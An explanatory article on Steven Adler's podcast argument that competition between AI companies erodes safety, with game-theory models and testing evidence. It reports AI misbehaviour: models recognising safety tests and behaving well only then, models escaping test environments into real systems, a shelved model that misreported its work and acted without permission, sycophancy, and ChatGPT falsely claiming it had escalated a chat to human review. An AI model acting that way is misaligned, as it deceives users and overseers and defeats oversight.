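# Steven Adler on the Future of Life Institute Podcast: "Why the AI Race Undermines Safety"

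## The episode and its guest

The Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety (with Steven Adler)*, released on 12 December 2025, is an 89-minute podcast interview about how competition between AI companies affects the safety of their products. Gus Docker, the podcast's host, talks to Steven Adler, who spent four years working on safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Adler's main claim is that AI companies take fewer precautions than they would without rivals. He thinks no company can fix this by slowing down on its own, so the precautions have to come from rules that bind all the competitors at once.

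Adler had made both points three months earlier to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, in Frazier and Adler's *Scaling Laws* (2025). That interview has a transcript, but for the podcast episode the Future of Life Institute posted only show notes, which spell the guest's name "Stephen", and a timestamped list of chapters. The sections below therefore reconstruct his arguments from those notes and from his essays and other interviews, and any quotations from him come from those sources.

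The Future of Life Institute, which hosts the podcast, is a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Its work includes giving grants and advocating at the United Nations, in Washington and in the European Union. Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, has used the same podcast to argue for building AI tools and against "races to replace people", in the words of the Institute's notes. Adler was therefore speaking to people who already agreed with the episode's title, so the invitation doesn't count as independent support for his view.

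### What the conversation covers

Docker's episode runs 88 minutes and 45 seconds and has a one-minute preview followed by seven chapters. The chapter lengths given here are calculated from the starting times and the total running time.

| Chapter | Starts at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Race dynamics and safety | 1:00 | 17 min 3 s |
| Chatbots and mental health | 18:03 | 12 min 39 s |
| Models outsmart safety tests | 30:42 | 10 min 19 s |
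| AI swarms and work | 41:01 | 13 min 20 s |
| Human bottlenecks and oversight | 54:21 | 12 min 2 s |
| Animals and superintelligence | 1:06:23 | 13 min 1 s |
| Safety capabilities and governance | 1:19:24 | 9 min 21 s |

The longest chapter covers the race that gives the episode its title, but it takes up only about a fifth of the conversation. Chatbots and jobs together take up 26 minutes. The governance chapter is the shortest, at nine minutes, even though the argument ends in a call for rules, so Adler's written proposals are a better guide to the remedies.

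Although the interview is about a race, it spends a long time on mental health and work, perhaps partly because of how Adler divides up the subject. He told Frazier that he prefers "impacts of AI" to the narrower phrase "AI safety", and that he has three questions in mind. The first is whether countries, mainly the United States and China, will come into conflict over who develops AI and how they use it. The second is how to keep control of AI systems and rule out their worst uses. The third is what happens to work, and to people's sense of purpose, even if the first two go well. The chapter list touches on all three.

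### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual tasks. These terms have no sharp boundaries. One of Adler's last teams at OpenAI tried to break AGI down into levels, because people who disagreed about when it would arrive sometimes meant different things by it. He described that project in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a two-hour interview with Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution podcast from May 2025. The interview is also the fullest account of Adler's career.

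*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Adler begins his explanation to Frazier with the fact that companies now train AI systems as agents, which take actions to reach a goal. Today the goal is often narrow, such as booking a hotel room, but the companies would like to hand over much larger and vaguer goals, such as curing cancer. The more open-ended the goal, the more room a system has to pursue it in ways people would object to.

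Misalignment is only one way AI could cause large-scale harm. Adler borrows a scheme from Google DeepMind that also includes misuse, where a person uses a capable system to cause harm (he mentions biological weapons), and accidents, where an army or a research group relies on a system that is less robust than they believed. Stopping a chatbot from swearing fits none of these categories. Adler calls such work "brand safety" because it mostly protects the company's reputation.

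A *safety test*, usually called an "evaluation" or "eval" in the field, checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Adler explained to Labenz that whoever builds one has to choose the tasks, decide what counts as good performance, and find a way to tell whether the model achieved it. His team built one called function deduction, in which the model made a series of guesses at a hidden mathematical output. The test was appealing because a grader could check the final answer without judging the model's strategy, however odd its guesses looked.

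The result also depends on the model's *scaffolding*, the tools and extra software around it. Adler's team found that GPT-3.5, and sometimes GPT-4, failed tasks by misplacing brackets when writing JSON, a common data format. A user could get around this reliability problem with simple corrective software, and the model would then do a task it had seemed incapable of in the test. Adler therefore wanted his team to keep the test separate from the scaffolding, so that testers could improve the scaffolding and run the same test again.

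### Adler's work at OpenAI

Adler has a degree in economics from Brown University and a master's in computer science from Georgia Tech. He was a management consultant and then chief of staff at the nonprofit Partnership on AI before he joined OpenAI, according to *Steven Adler*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020, when it had about 180 people, roughly 30 of whom worked on products. Within a week or so, his manager, Mira Murati, called to say that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. About seven people left at first, and others followed over the next two or three months. Adler stresses that he knows about the quarrel only second-hand. He understands that those who left thought OpenAI had started selling AI before it was ready to govern how customers would use it, though they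 didn't object to selling AI as such.

His first job was product safety. OpenAI had no content policy yet, only some restrictions on particular uses. He says its automatic filter for harmful text was very inaccurate, and that he improved it somewhat just by changing the confidence threshold for flagging text. He later worked on a replacement, and then on the moderation API, which developers can use to check text for harmful content.

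He then led the deployment of GPT-4, from shortly before the model finished training until the first approvals for early use, before the full launch. During this time, OpenAI hired a panel of skilled forecasters to predict how the public would react to a splashy release compared with a quieter one. The worry was that the release would speed up the whole industry. Adler remembers a "pretty big schism" among the staff. Some mainly wanted to know whether people could do harm with GPT-4 itself. Others feared that it would set off a race, and a few more months of testing wouldn't have resolved their objection because it didn't depend on the model being dangerous.

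After GPT-4, he moved to the governance team, where he and a colleague, Rosie Campbell, led the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. The team also tested whether AI systems could do useful AI research, and OpenAI published the code for many of its tests. The team later became the AGI Readiness team under Miles Brundage. It examined what it would take for the world to be ready if OpenAI, or anyone else, succeeded in building AGI. Adler's main project there was personhood credentials, a way for people to prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. For example, someone could use cryptography to show that they hold a valid US passport without disclosing its contents.

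Adler left OpenAI late in 2024 and announced it on 27 January 2025 in a post on X, which *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes at length. "An AGI race is a very risky gamble, with huge downside," he wrote. He said that no lab had a solution to alignment, that racing made it less likely that anyone would find one in time, and that the companies were in "a really bad equilibrium" in which one developer cutting corners pushes all of them to speed up. He also said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. That day, investors were reacting to a strong and apparently cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that he would bring some releases forward.

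Adler now writes a newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, and still openly disagrees with OpenAI, his former employer. He was one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the company's nonprofit parent should keep control of the business. A recent essay listed in his Roots of Progress Institute profile discusses questions he thinks OpenAI left unanswered in an investigation of rogue hacking. But Labenz found him even-handed and at times charitable. In their conversation, Adler credited OpenAI with better safety tools and guessed that at least some of its leaders would prefer a safer course than the one they feel able to take.

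### What he could see from there

Adler's most useful testimony is about discussions he took part in. He told Labenz that when another developer decided to allow some use of its models without a particular guardrail, that was "a meaningful consideration for us" in deciding whether OpenAI should allow it too. This is first-hand evidence that OpenAI considered rivals' choices in its safety decisions, but it doesn't show how large the effect was. Adler didn't say how many times a rival's move changed the outcome, and he conceded that the reasoning could be sound in any single case, since one more company offering something already on sale may add little harm.

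Adler also saw the company change. New employees in his day heard that OpenAI was not just a research lab but also a product company. About halfway through his time there, a speaker opened a safety off-site by calling it not just a product company but also a research lab. Adler asked which of the 60 or 70 people in the room had worked at OpenAI before it had a commercial business. About four had, and Adler was not one of them. The sample is small, and a growing company will always have many newcomers, but the result fits his account that OpenAI's commercial side began as a way to pay for the research.

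Adler is fairly open about how much he could not see at OpenAI. The company restricted information more tightly as it grew, and even on the AGI Readiness team he sometimes found it hard to tell which models were coming, when, or what they would be able to do. He concludes that outsiders shouldn't take comfort when a company's employees raise no alarm, because the employees may simply not know. That seems right to me, but it also weakens some of his own evidence. He said he knew of no rigorous analysis at OpenAI of whether people could keep control of AI systems that improve themselves. Such an analysis might have existed without his having access to it, and he allowed that the company might have reasons to keep one private.

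Adler told Labenz he wasn't sure about the motives of OpenAI's leaders. Asked about the collapse of the Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, he claimed no special insight and deferred to Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI is the only frontier developer Adler has worked for, so his comments about the private fears of Anthropic or Google are also inference, though informed.

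Adler had left OpenAI about a year before the episode came out. His account of how the company weighed safety against competition between the end of 2020 and late 2024 is firsthand. For anything AI companies did in 2025, he had to rely largely on what they published and what others reported, so his interpretation of those events should carry the weight of an expert outsider's view.

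## How competition between AI companies works against safety

In his January 2025 post, Adler described a "really bad equilibrium". In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Even if a lab truly wants to develop AGI responsibly, "others can still cut ...", he wrote in the post, which Nolan quotes. Such an equilibrium doesn't require anyone to be reckless, so replacing one company's executives with more careful people might not change much.

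Written out as premises, the argument is short:

1. Safety work takes time.
2. A company that takes longer loses market position.
3. No company can bind its rivals to take the same time.
4. So even a careful company moves faster than it would if it had no rivals.

AI companies are under clear pressure not to fall behind. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly working on stronger models, according to Fortune (2026). Chief executives have also made Adler's point about the difficulty of binding rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two of them at Davos that January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September,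 Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These statements are weak evidence of good intentions, since an executive who means to keep racing loses nothing by offering to stop when everyone else does, but they do suggest that the companies have no agreement they can rely on.

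Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because a company also loses if its product causes a disaster. If it expects that loss to be large enough, it will test thoroughly however fast its rivals move.

### An example with two companies

Suppose two companies are about to release competing models in a market worth 100 (all numbers here are invented). Each can test thoroughly or rush. If they release at the same time, they get 50 each. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. An accident costs each company 200, whichever model caused it, because customers turn against the whole industry. The probability of an accident is 2% if both test, 10% if one rushes and 20% if both rush.

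A company's expected payoff is its market share minus the probability of an accident times the loss the accident would cause. When both companies test, for example, each expects 50 − 0.02 × 200 = 46. The last column shows the same calculation with a loss of 400.

| Choices | Accident costs each company 200 | Accident costs each company 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 46 each | 42 each |
| One rushes | Rusher 60, tester 0 | Rusher 40, tester −20 |
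| Both rush | 10 each | −30 each |

At a cost of 200, a company does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 60 rather than 46 if the rival tests, and 10 rather than 0 if the rival rushes. Both companies therefore rush and get 10 each, although they would get 46 each if both tested. At a cost of 400, a company does better by testing whatever its rival does. It gets 42 rather than 40 if the rival tests, and −20 rather than −30 if the rival rushes.

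Companies switch from rushing to testing as the cost of an accident rises from 300 to 375. Rushing always gains a company an extra 30 of the market. If its rival tests, rushing adds 8 percentage points of risk, so rushing is the better choice as long as an accident costs less than 30/0.08 = 375. If its rival rushes, rushing adds 10 points, and the limit is 30/0.10 = 300. Between those two limits, each company prefers to do the opposite of the other, so one rushes and one tests.

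In this calculation, a company counts only the cost it expects to bear itself, which may be much smaller than the damage. At a cost of 200, a company that rushes alone adds 16 to its own expected loss and 16 to its rival's. If it counted both, it would test, because the total of 32 is more than the 30 it gains by rushing. Harm to the public counts only if customers, courts or regulators make the company pay for it, and even then the company can't lose more than everything it has.

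The race also depends on how likely each company thinks accidents are. A company that thinks they are unlikely will rush where a more worried one would test, and the worried one then has to decide how far it is willing to fall behind. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a model where safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate and disaster becomes possible once the leading company's technology overtakes it. The companies race perpetually if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Racing is therefore hardest to stop when the risk is low, or perhaps when the companies merely believe it is.

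Each company in the example is tempted to rush because being first earns it an extra 30 and the other company bears half of the added loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates these two incentives in a larger model. Removing the reward for speed lowers the probability of catastrophe to 12%, even if developers still ignore the losses they impose on each other. That closes about 91% of the gap between racing and full coordination. Keeping the reward but making every developer count the whole loss lowers the probability only to 33%, which closes about 61% of the gap. The two effects add up to more than 100% because each incentive strengthens the other. The model assumes a heavy race and fits the strength of the contest to it, so the percentages are illustrative. The two-company example also shows the importance of the reward, since without the extra 30, neither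 company would gain by rushing, however small the loss from an accident.

### Evidence of cut corners

The main public evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report by Cristina Criddle, which Goldbach reposted in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that it had become less thorough. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a model built for complex reasoning. People familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures" from Meta, Google, xAI and others. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had longer than some other testers, with three weeks for o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

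OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could well explain some of the reduction, since a week of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual ones would. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A tester with less than a week could not have found anything that took that long.

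In the same report, Adler commented on a different shortcut. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models, for instance by training one further on virology data to see whether it could help make a virus more transmissible. Such tests show what a determined user might get out of a model, but they require outside experts, special data and computing power. According to the report, OpenAI had done them only in a limited way, on an older and less capable model. Adler praised the commitment but said that if OpenAI wasn't following through, "the public deserves to know". He said that without such tests, the companies could be underestimating the worst risks. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to do this kind of test and that it was open about its methods in its reports.

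OpenAI ran some safety tests on earlier versions of a model, known as checkpoints, and then updated the model before release. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final model.

These events are in the past and can't show how OpenAI tests its current models. David Robinson gave a more recent account when he resigned and published an essay in the Atlantic in October 2026. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its preparedness framework (its policy for handling severe risks) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear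 power and aviation.

Robinson mainly criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

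Robinson's account supports Adler's claim that OpenAI rushed, but it supports his explanation less clearly. Robinson titled his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". A company might rush because rivals are close behind, or because its managers prefer to release products and fix them later. If the problem is mostly cultural, new leadership at OpenAI could do a lot to fix it without an agreement between competitors. The sources in the Financial Times report named competition as the cause, but they were anonymous. Neither account shows how long OpenAI would have tested without competitors.

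### The race to the top

Anthropic has popularised a more hopeful view of competition, the "race to the top". In this view, a company shows that it can build leading models while putting safety first, customers and employees reward it, and its rivals have to become safer to keep up. Its proponents reject the premise that taking precautions weakens a company's market position.

Competition seems to help with the kinds of safety that make a product better, and Adler agrees that it can. Customers get upset when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, so the company hurries to fix it. Once it has a fix, its rivals come under pressure to find one too. But customers have much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, and they may never find out.

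Adler objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He calls this the "adoption problem": every developer with a dangerous enough model has to adopt good enough practices, but a race to the top mainly affects those who want to be seen near the top. His example is Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy for handling severe risks. Anthropic often cites the framework as proof that rivals will follow a good example, but Meta didn't publish its own until 17 months later.

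The example also gives some support to the idea of a race to the top, since Meta eventually followed without a rule binding all the companies. But 17 months is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months, and a company that has a framework may not have a strict one or obey it. Adler wants the companies to combine a race to the top with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum standards for everyone. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of claiming that the race is enough by itself.

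### When a rival's word is not enough

Adler's argument assumes that a company that slows down will lose ground. But its rivals might slow down too once they saw it happen, and then nobody would need a binding agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* examines when this would work.

In their model, two companies improve their technology at the same steady speed until each chooses to stop, and a company that stops can't restart. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either company is still developing its technology, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

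When the two are level at technology $t$, a company no longer gains by going further alone once

$$D_i \log \pi(t,t) \leq \lambda(t).$$

The left side is the proportional increase in a company's profits from a little more development if its rival stands still. The right side is the rate at which disaster strikes. If the companies can see each other perfectly and each knows the other is rational, both stop by the time this condition holds. A company that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. The race ends without a contract, although the companies still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

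Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each company sees immediately when the other stops. If news of a stop arrives slowly enough, the companies may race forever, because the one that stops first could fall too far behind before the other responds. In their numerical example, this is possible only if the news takes, on average, more than 15 times as long to arrive as the expected wait for a disaster.

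Distrust does more damage. Each company now thinks its rival may be "crazy", meaning it will never stop, whatever happens. Trust here means the probability that the rival is rational.

- **Low trust:** neither company ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Intermediate trust:** rational companies may stop together at once, or both may race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- **High trust:** stopping first becomes worth the gamble, and the probability that two rational companies race forever shrinks with the square of the odds.

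When trust is high, the probability that two rational companies race forever is at most $(\bar{\ell}/\ell)^2$, where $\ell$ is the odds that the rival is rational and $\bar{\ell}$ is the level at which high trust begins. With the paper's example values and an average news delay of two units of time, trust is low when the probability that the rival is rational is below about 9%, and high when it is above about 17%. These thresholds are so low because, in the example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as never stopping. If each company gives the other an even chance of being rational, two rational companies race forever at most about 4% of the time.

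Even high trust between reasonable competitors doesn't make the world safe in this model. If each company really has an even chance of being crazy, there is a 75% chance that at least one is, and then the disaster happens anyway. Adler's fear that "others can still cut corners" is partly a fear of such a company.

Better monitoring can also backfire. It makes stopping first less risky, but it also reduces what a company loses by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. At a trust level of about 8% in the same example, the companies might stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, racing is the only outcome. Below about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Clark concludes in *Import AI 468* that a slowdown would need shared information and tools for verifying it. He is a co-founder of Anthropic,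 so he has a stake in how such a scheme would work.

The model fits a permanent halt better than a few extra weeks of testing, which a company can end whenever it likes. Fudenberg and Koh note that their guarantee for companies that can observe each other perfectly fails if a company can restart development, although the threat of restarting might also help restrain a rival. The model also covers only two companies, while the real race has more. If the danger persisted after development stopped, a high existing risk could prolong the race, because the companies would have less future profit to protect.

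### Evidence that competition can help

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has rewarded companies for building better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from a model in realistic conversations. A second model scores the results. Misalignment measured this way fell sharply in 2025, even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved, but xAI did not follow this pattern.

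This is a good reply to the claim that safety work takes time. An automated audit can give developers a score to improve with each version, so care and speed conflict less than they used to. The reply also weakens the simple view that models must become less aligned as the race intensifies. It is less clear whether competition caused the improvement. A company without rivals would also want models that follow instructions, and Rinehart gives no figures that would help separate that motive from the effect of competition. xAI, the exception, looks very much like an example of Adler's adoption problem. Rinehart himself says the trend may not survive the next big jump in capability, and the reliability of the scores depends on the quality of the tests.

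A more direct counterexample came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a "rare case" of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

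So a company in a close race can hold back a stronger model, and Adler's argument is false if it means that competition always overrides safety. The two-company example allows for this, since testing becomes worthwhile once a company expects an accident to do it enough harm. During the summer, according to PBS, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and got into real computer systems, and both companies paused some evaluations. By September, OpenAI had good reason to give more weight to the harm an accident could do.

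But customers would also have noticed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Few businesses want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back. The decision is weaker evidence of what a company would do with a model that served its customers well but was dangerous to everyone else. OpenAI also stayed in the race. It turned to making its future models safer, and it expected those models to be even more capable. OpenAI had also set its own safety standard, and its decision didn't oblige a rival to hold back a similar model.

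## Chatbot harms, safety tests and the limits of human oversight

Customers had good reason to dislike the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, but other faults make a product more popular. One is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Stanford researchers tested 11 leading AI systems from American, French and Chinese companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*, describes one case from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for looking for a bin. A popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home.

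The researchers also observed about 2,400 people discussing conflicts in their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used an over-affirming chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or change. Making its tone more neutral without changing the content made no difference. Yet people trusted and preferred the chatbots that took their side, so a company that fixes the problem may make its product less appealing. That would undermine the race to the top, which depends on customers rewarding safer products.

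### How OpenAI released a sycophantic model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update four days later. Developers train a chatbot partly by rewarding the answers that score best on some measure. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. When one user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth.

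OpenAI admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but trials with users had gone well, and the company launched the update anyway.

Adler gave a mostly technical explanation for ChatGPT's sycophancy. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, he told Goldman (2025) that the model plainly violated OpenAI's written rules for its behaviour, which include a section against sycophancy. He said nobody could fully solve the problem yet because it is a side effect of training models to be helpful. Training a model not to flatter people, he said, might only teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

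A week later, Adler asked whether the right tests would have been enough. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he wrote that he had begun to fear that preventing misbehaviour might be "way harder than today's world can manage". He ran his own sycophancy tests on ChatGPT after the rollback, and in the essay's subtitle he called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "We're a long way from making AI behave."

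Even without rivals, a company would want satisfied users and could train a sycophantic model by trusting their ratings too much. Competition for users strengthens the temptation to rely on those ratings, and it may have made OpenAI less willing to delay an update that users liked. But Adler has said that a sycophancy test costs less than $10 in computing power. OpenAI would have saved almost no time by skipping it, so carelessness seems a better explanation than a deliberate sacrifice of safety for speed.

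### From flattery to delusion

Agreement does the most harm when the user's idea is false and important to them. Researchers at Stanford studied the transcripts of 19 real conversations that had become what they call delusional spirals. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes how a person typically offers a grandiose or paranoid idea, and the model affirms it and sometimes helps to elaborate it. The idea grows as the model keeps supplying attention and reassurance without the resistance that a friend or therapist would offer. One of the participants died by suicide. The 19 transcripts can't show how common such spirals are.

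Adler studied one case in detail. Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built *classifiers*, programs that sort text automatically, to look for unhealthy patterns in conversations. Adler ran some of them on Brooks's chats. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was special, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

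When Brooks began to see what had happened, ChatGPT repeatedly produced false reports that it had referred the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no ability to do. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that although he knew the system well, the messages were so convincing that he contacted OpenAI to check. Brooks had also written to OpenAI's support staff, who sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI answered that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress.

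Adler doesn't think these problems are "intrinsic to AI". He wants companies to staff their support teams better, properly use the detection tools they already have, and nudge users to end very long chats. Most of this is ordinary product work, and a company could do it without waiting for its rivals.

### Asking OpenAI for proof

Adler made a broader demand in an October 2025 New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. When he led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, his team found that a role-playing game built on the company's models was producing large amounts of sexual content, some of it involving children. OpenAI then banned erotic uses, in part because it had no tools to manage them safely. On 14 October 2025, Altman said that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler wanted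 evidence, and suggested that OpenAI report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter.

The essay partly blames competition, but most of its examples concern other safety promises, such as xAI's late publication of its safety framework. Adler's recollection that OpenAI took rivals' looser guardrails into account is better evidence, though he also told Cognitive Revolution that the company became more permissive as its safety tools improved. Both explanations could apply to erotica.

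In the week the essay appeared, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. The estimates below come from *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. The test scores, from Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, are the share of responses that met OpenAI's own standards in automated tests.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
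|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI said that spring that it had 500 million weekly users. At that number, 0.07% would be 350,000 people and 0.15% would be 750,000. These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. OpenAI pointed out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any product with this many users will reach some people who have them.

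Adler objected that OpenAI had left out earlier figures for comparison, so nobody could tell whether users were doing better. The test scores partly resolve this objection because they compare two models, but OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests, and the scores don't measure how many people recovered or came to harm.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, in August 2026. On 14 October, eight American states sued the company. They allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits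 Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so they aren't eight independent investigations.

Lawsuits could make companies more careful even if they keep racing. In the two-company example, each company rushes because it bears too little of the harm it causes, and paying damages would make it bear more. Sycophancy persists in chatbots. The developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of people who ask the company's chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance, which found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of the conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

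### When a model can recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves in roughly the same way during the test as it does afterwards. If the model can tell the two apart, it may behave well only in the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of real tasks, recognises a share $r$ of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The testers will then measure a rate of

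$$p(1-r).$$

If $p$ is 5% and $r$ is 90%, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests. They would get the same result from a model that is ten times safer and never recognises a test. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. A good result is therefore harder to interpret than a bad one, which at least shows that the model can misbehave.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026 that models are getting better at recognising tests. They have also started to cheat more. Evaluators therefore have to guess how a model that recognises a test would act outside one.

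Outside evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. No law requires developers to give them access, Chan told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side." Testers often share a single connection to the model, with limited usage, and some now get days where they used to get weeks. Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about undisclosed software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

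Even a thorough test just before release may come too late. Shortly before the Axios report, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should start testing during training, because a capable misaligned model could do harm at that stage.

Models get better at recognising tests as they become more capable in general, so a developer with no competitors would face this problem too. Competition matters because it leaves less time to invent better tests before the next model arrives. It explains less about the evaluators' weak position, since a monopolist could refuse them access just as easily and might have less reason to seek their approval. Required audits would address that weakness more directly than a slower race would.

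### More work than people can check

A company can now run a large group of AI agents at once, sometimes called a swarm, and the agents can produce work faster than people can read it. If 100 agents each propose 20 changes a day to a company's software, and a careful engineer can review 40 changes a day, the company needs 50 reviewers to check everything. With ten reviewers, it can either accept 400 changes a day and leave most of the agents idle, or accept all 2,000 and leave four out of five unreviewed.

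A rival that chooses the second option gets five times as much work from the same agents, at least until something goes wrong. Adler's general argument seems to apply most strongly here. Any company would like to save on reviewers, but one without rivals could wait for them. Review is also easy to weaken gradually, for example by checking only the changes that look risky. Each step may be reasonable on its own, because most software changes are harmless and some, such as spelling corrections, don't need an expert's approval.

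One compromise is to have AI systems check each other's work. This removes the bottleneck, but a checker similar to the agents it supervises may miss the same mistakes, and someone still has to find out whether the checker is reliable. Adler raised a related concern in an April 2025 essay on how AI companies use AI internally, noting that they rely on their own models to secure the systems those models run on. He urged the companies to monitor this use for signs of deception.

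Where people stay involved, it may be because the agents still need help, not because the company has decided to keep a safeguard. If so, their share of the work will fall as the agents improve, unless the company chooses to protect it. Helping an agent produce working code is also a different job from looking for hidden dangers in that code.

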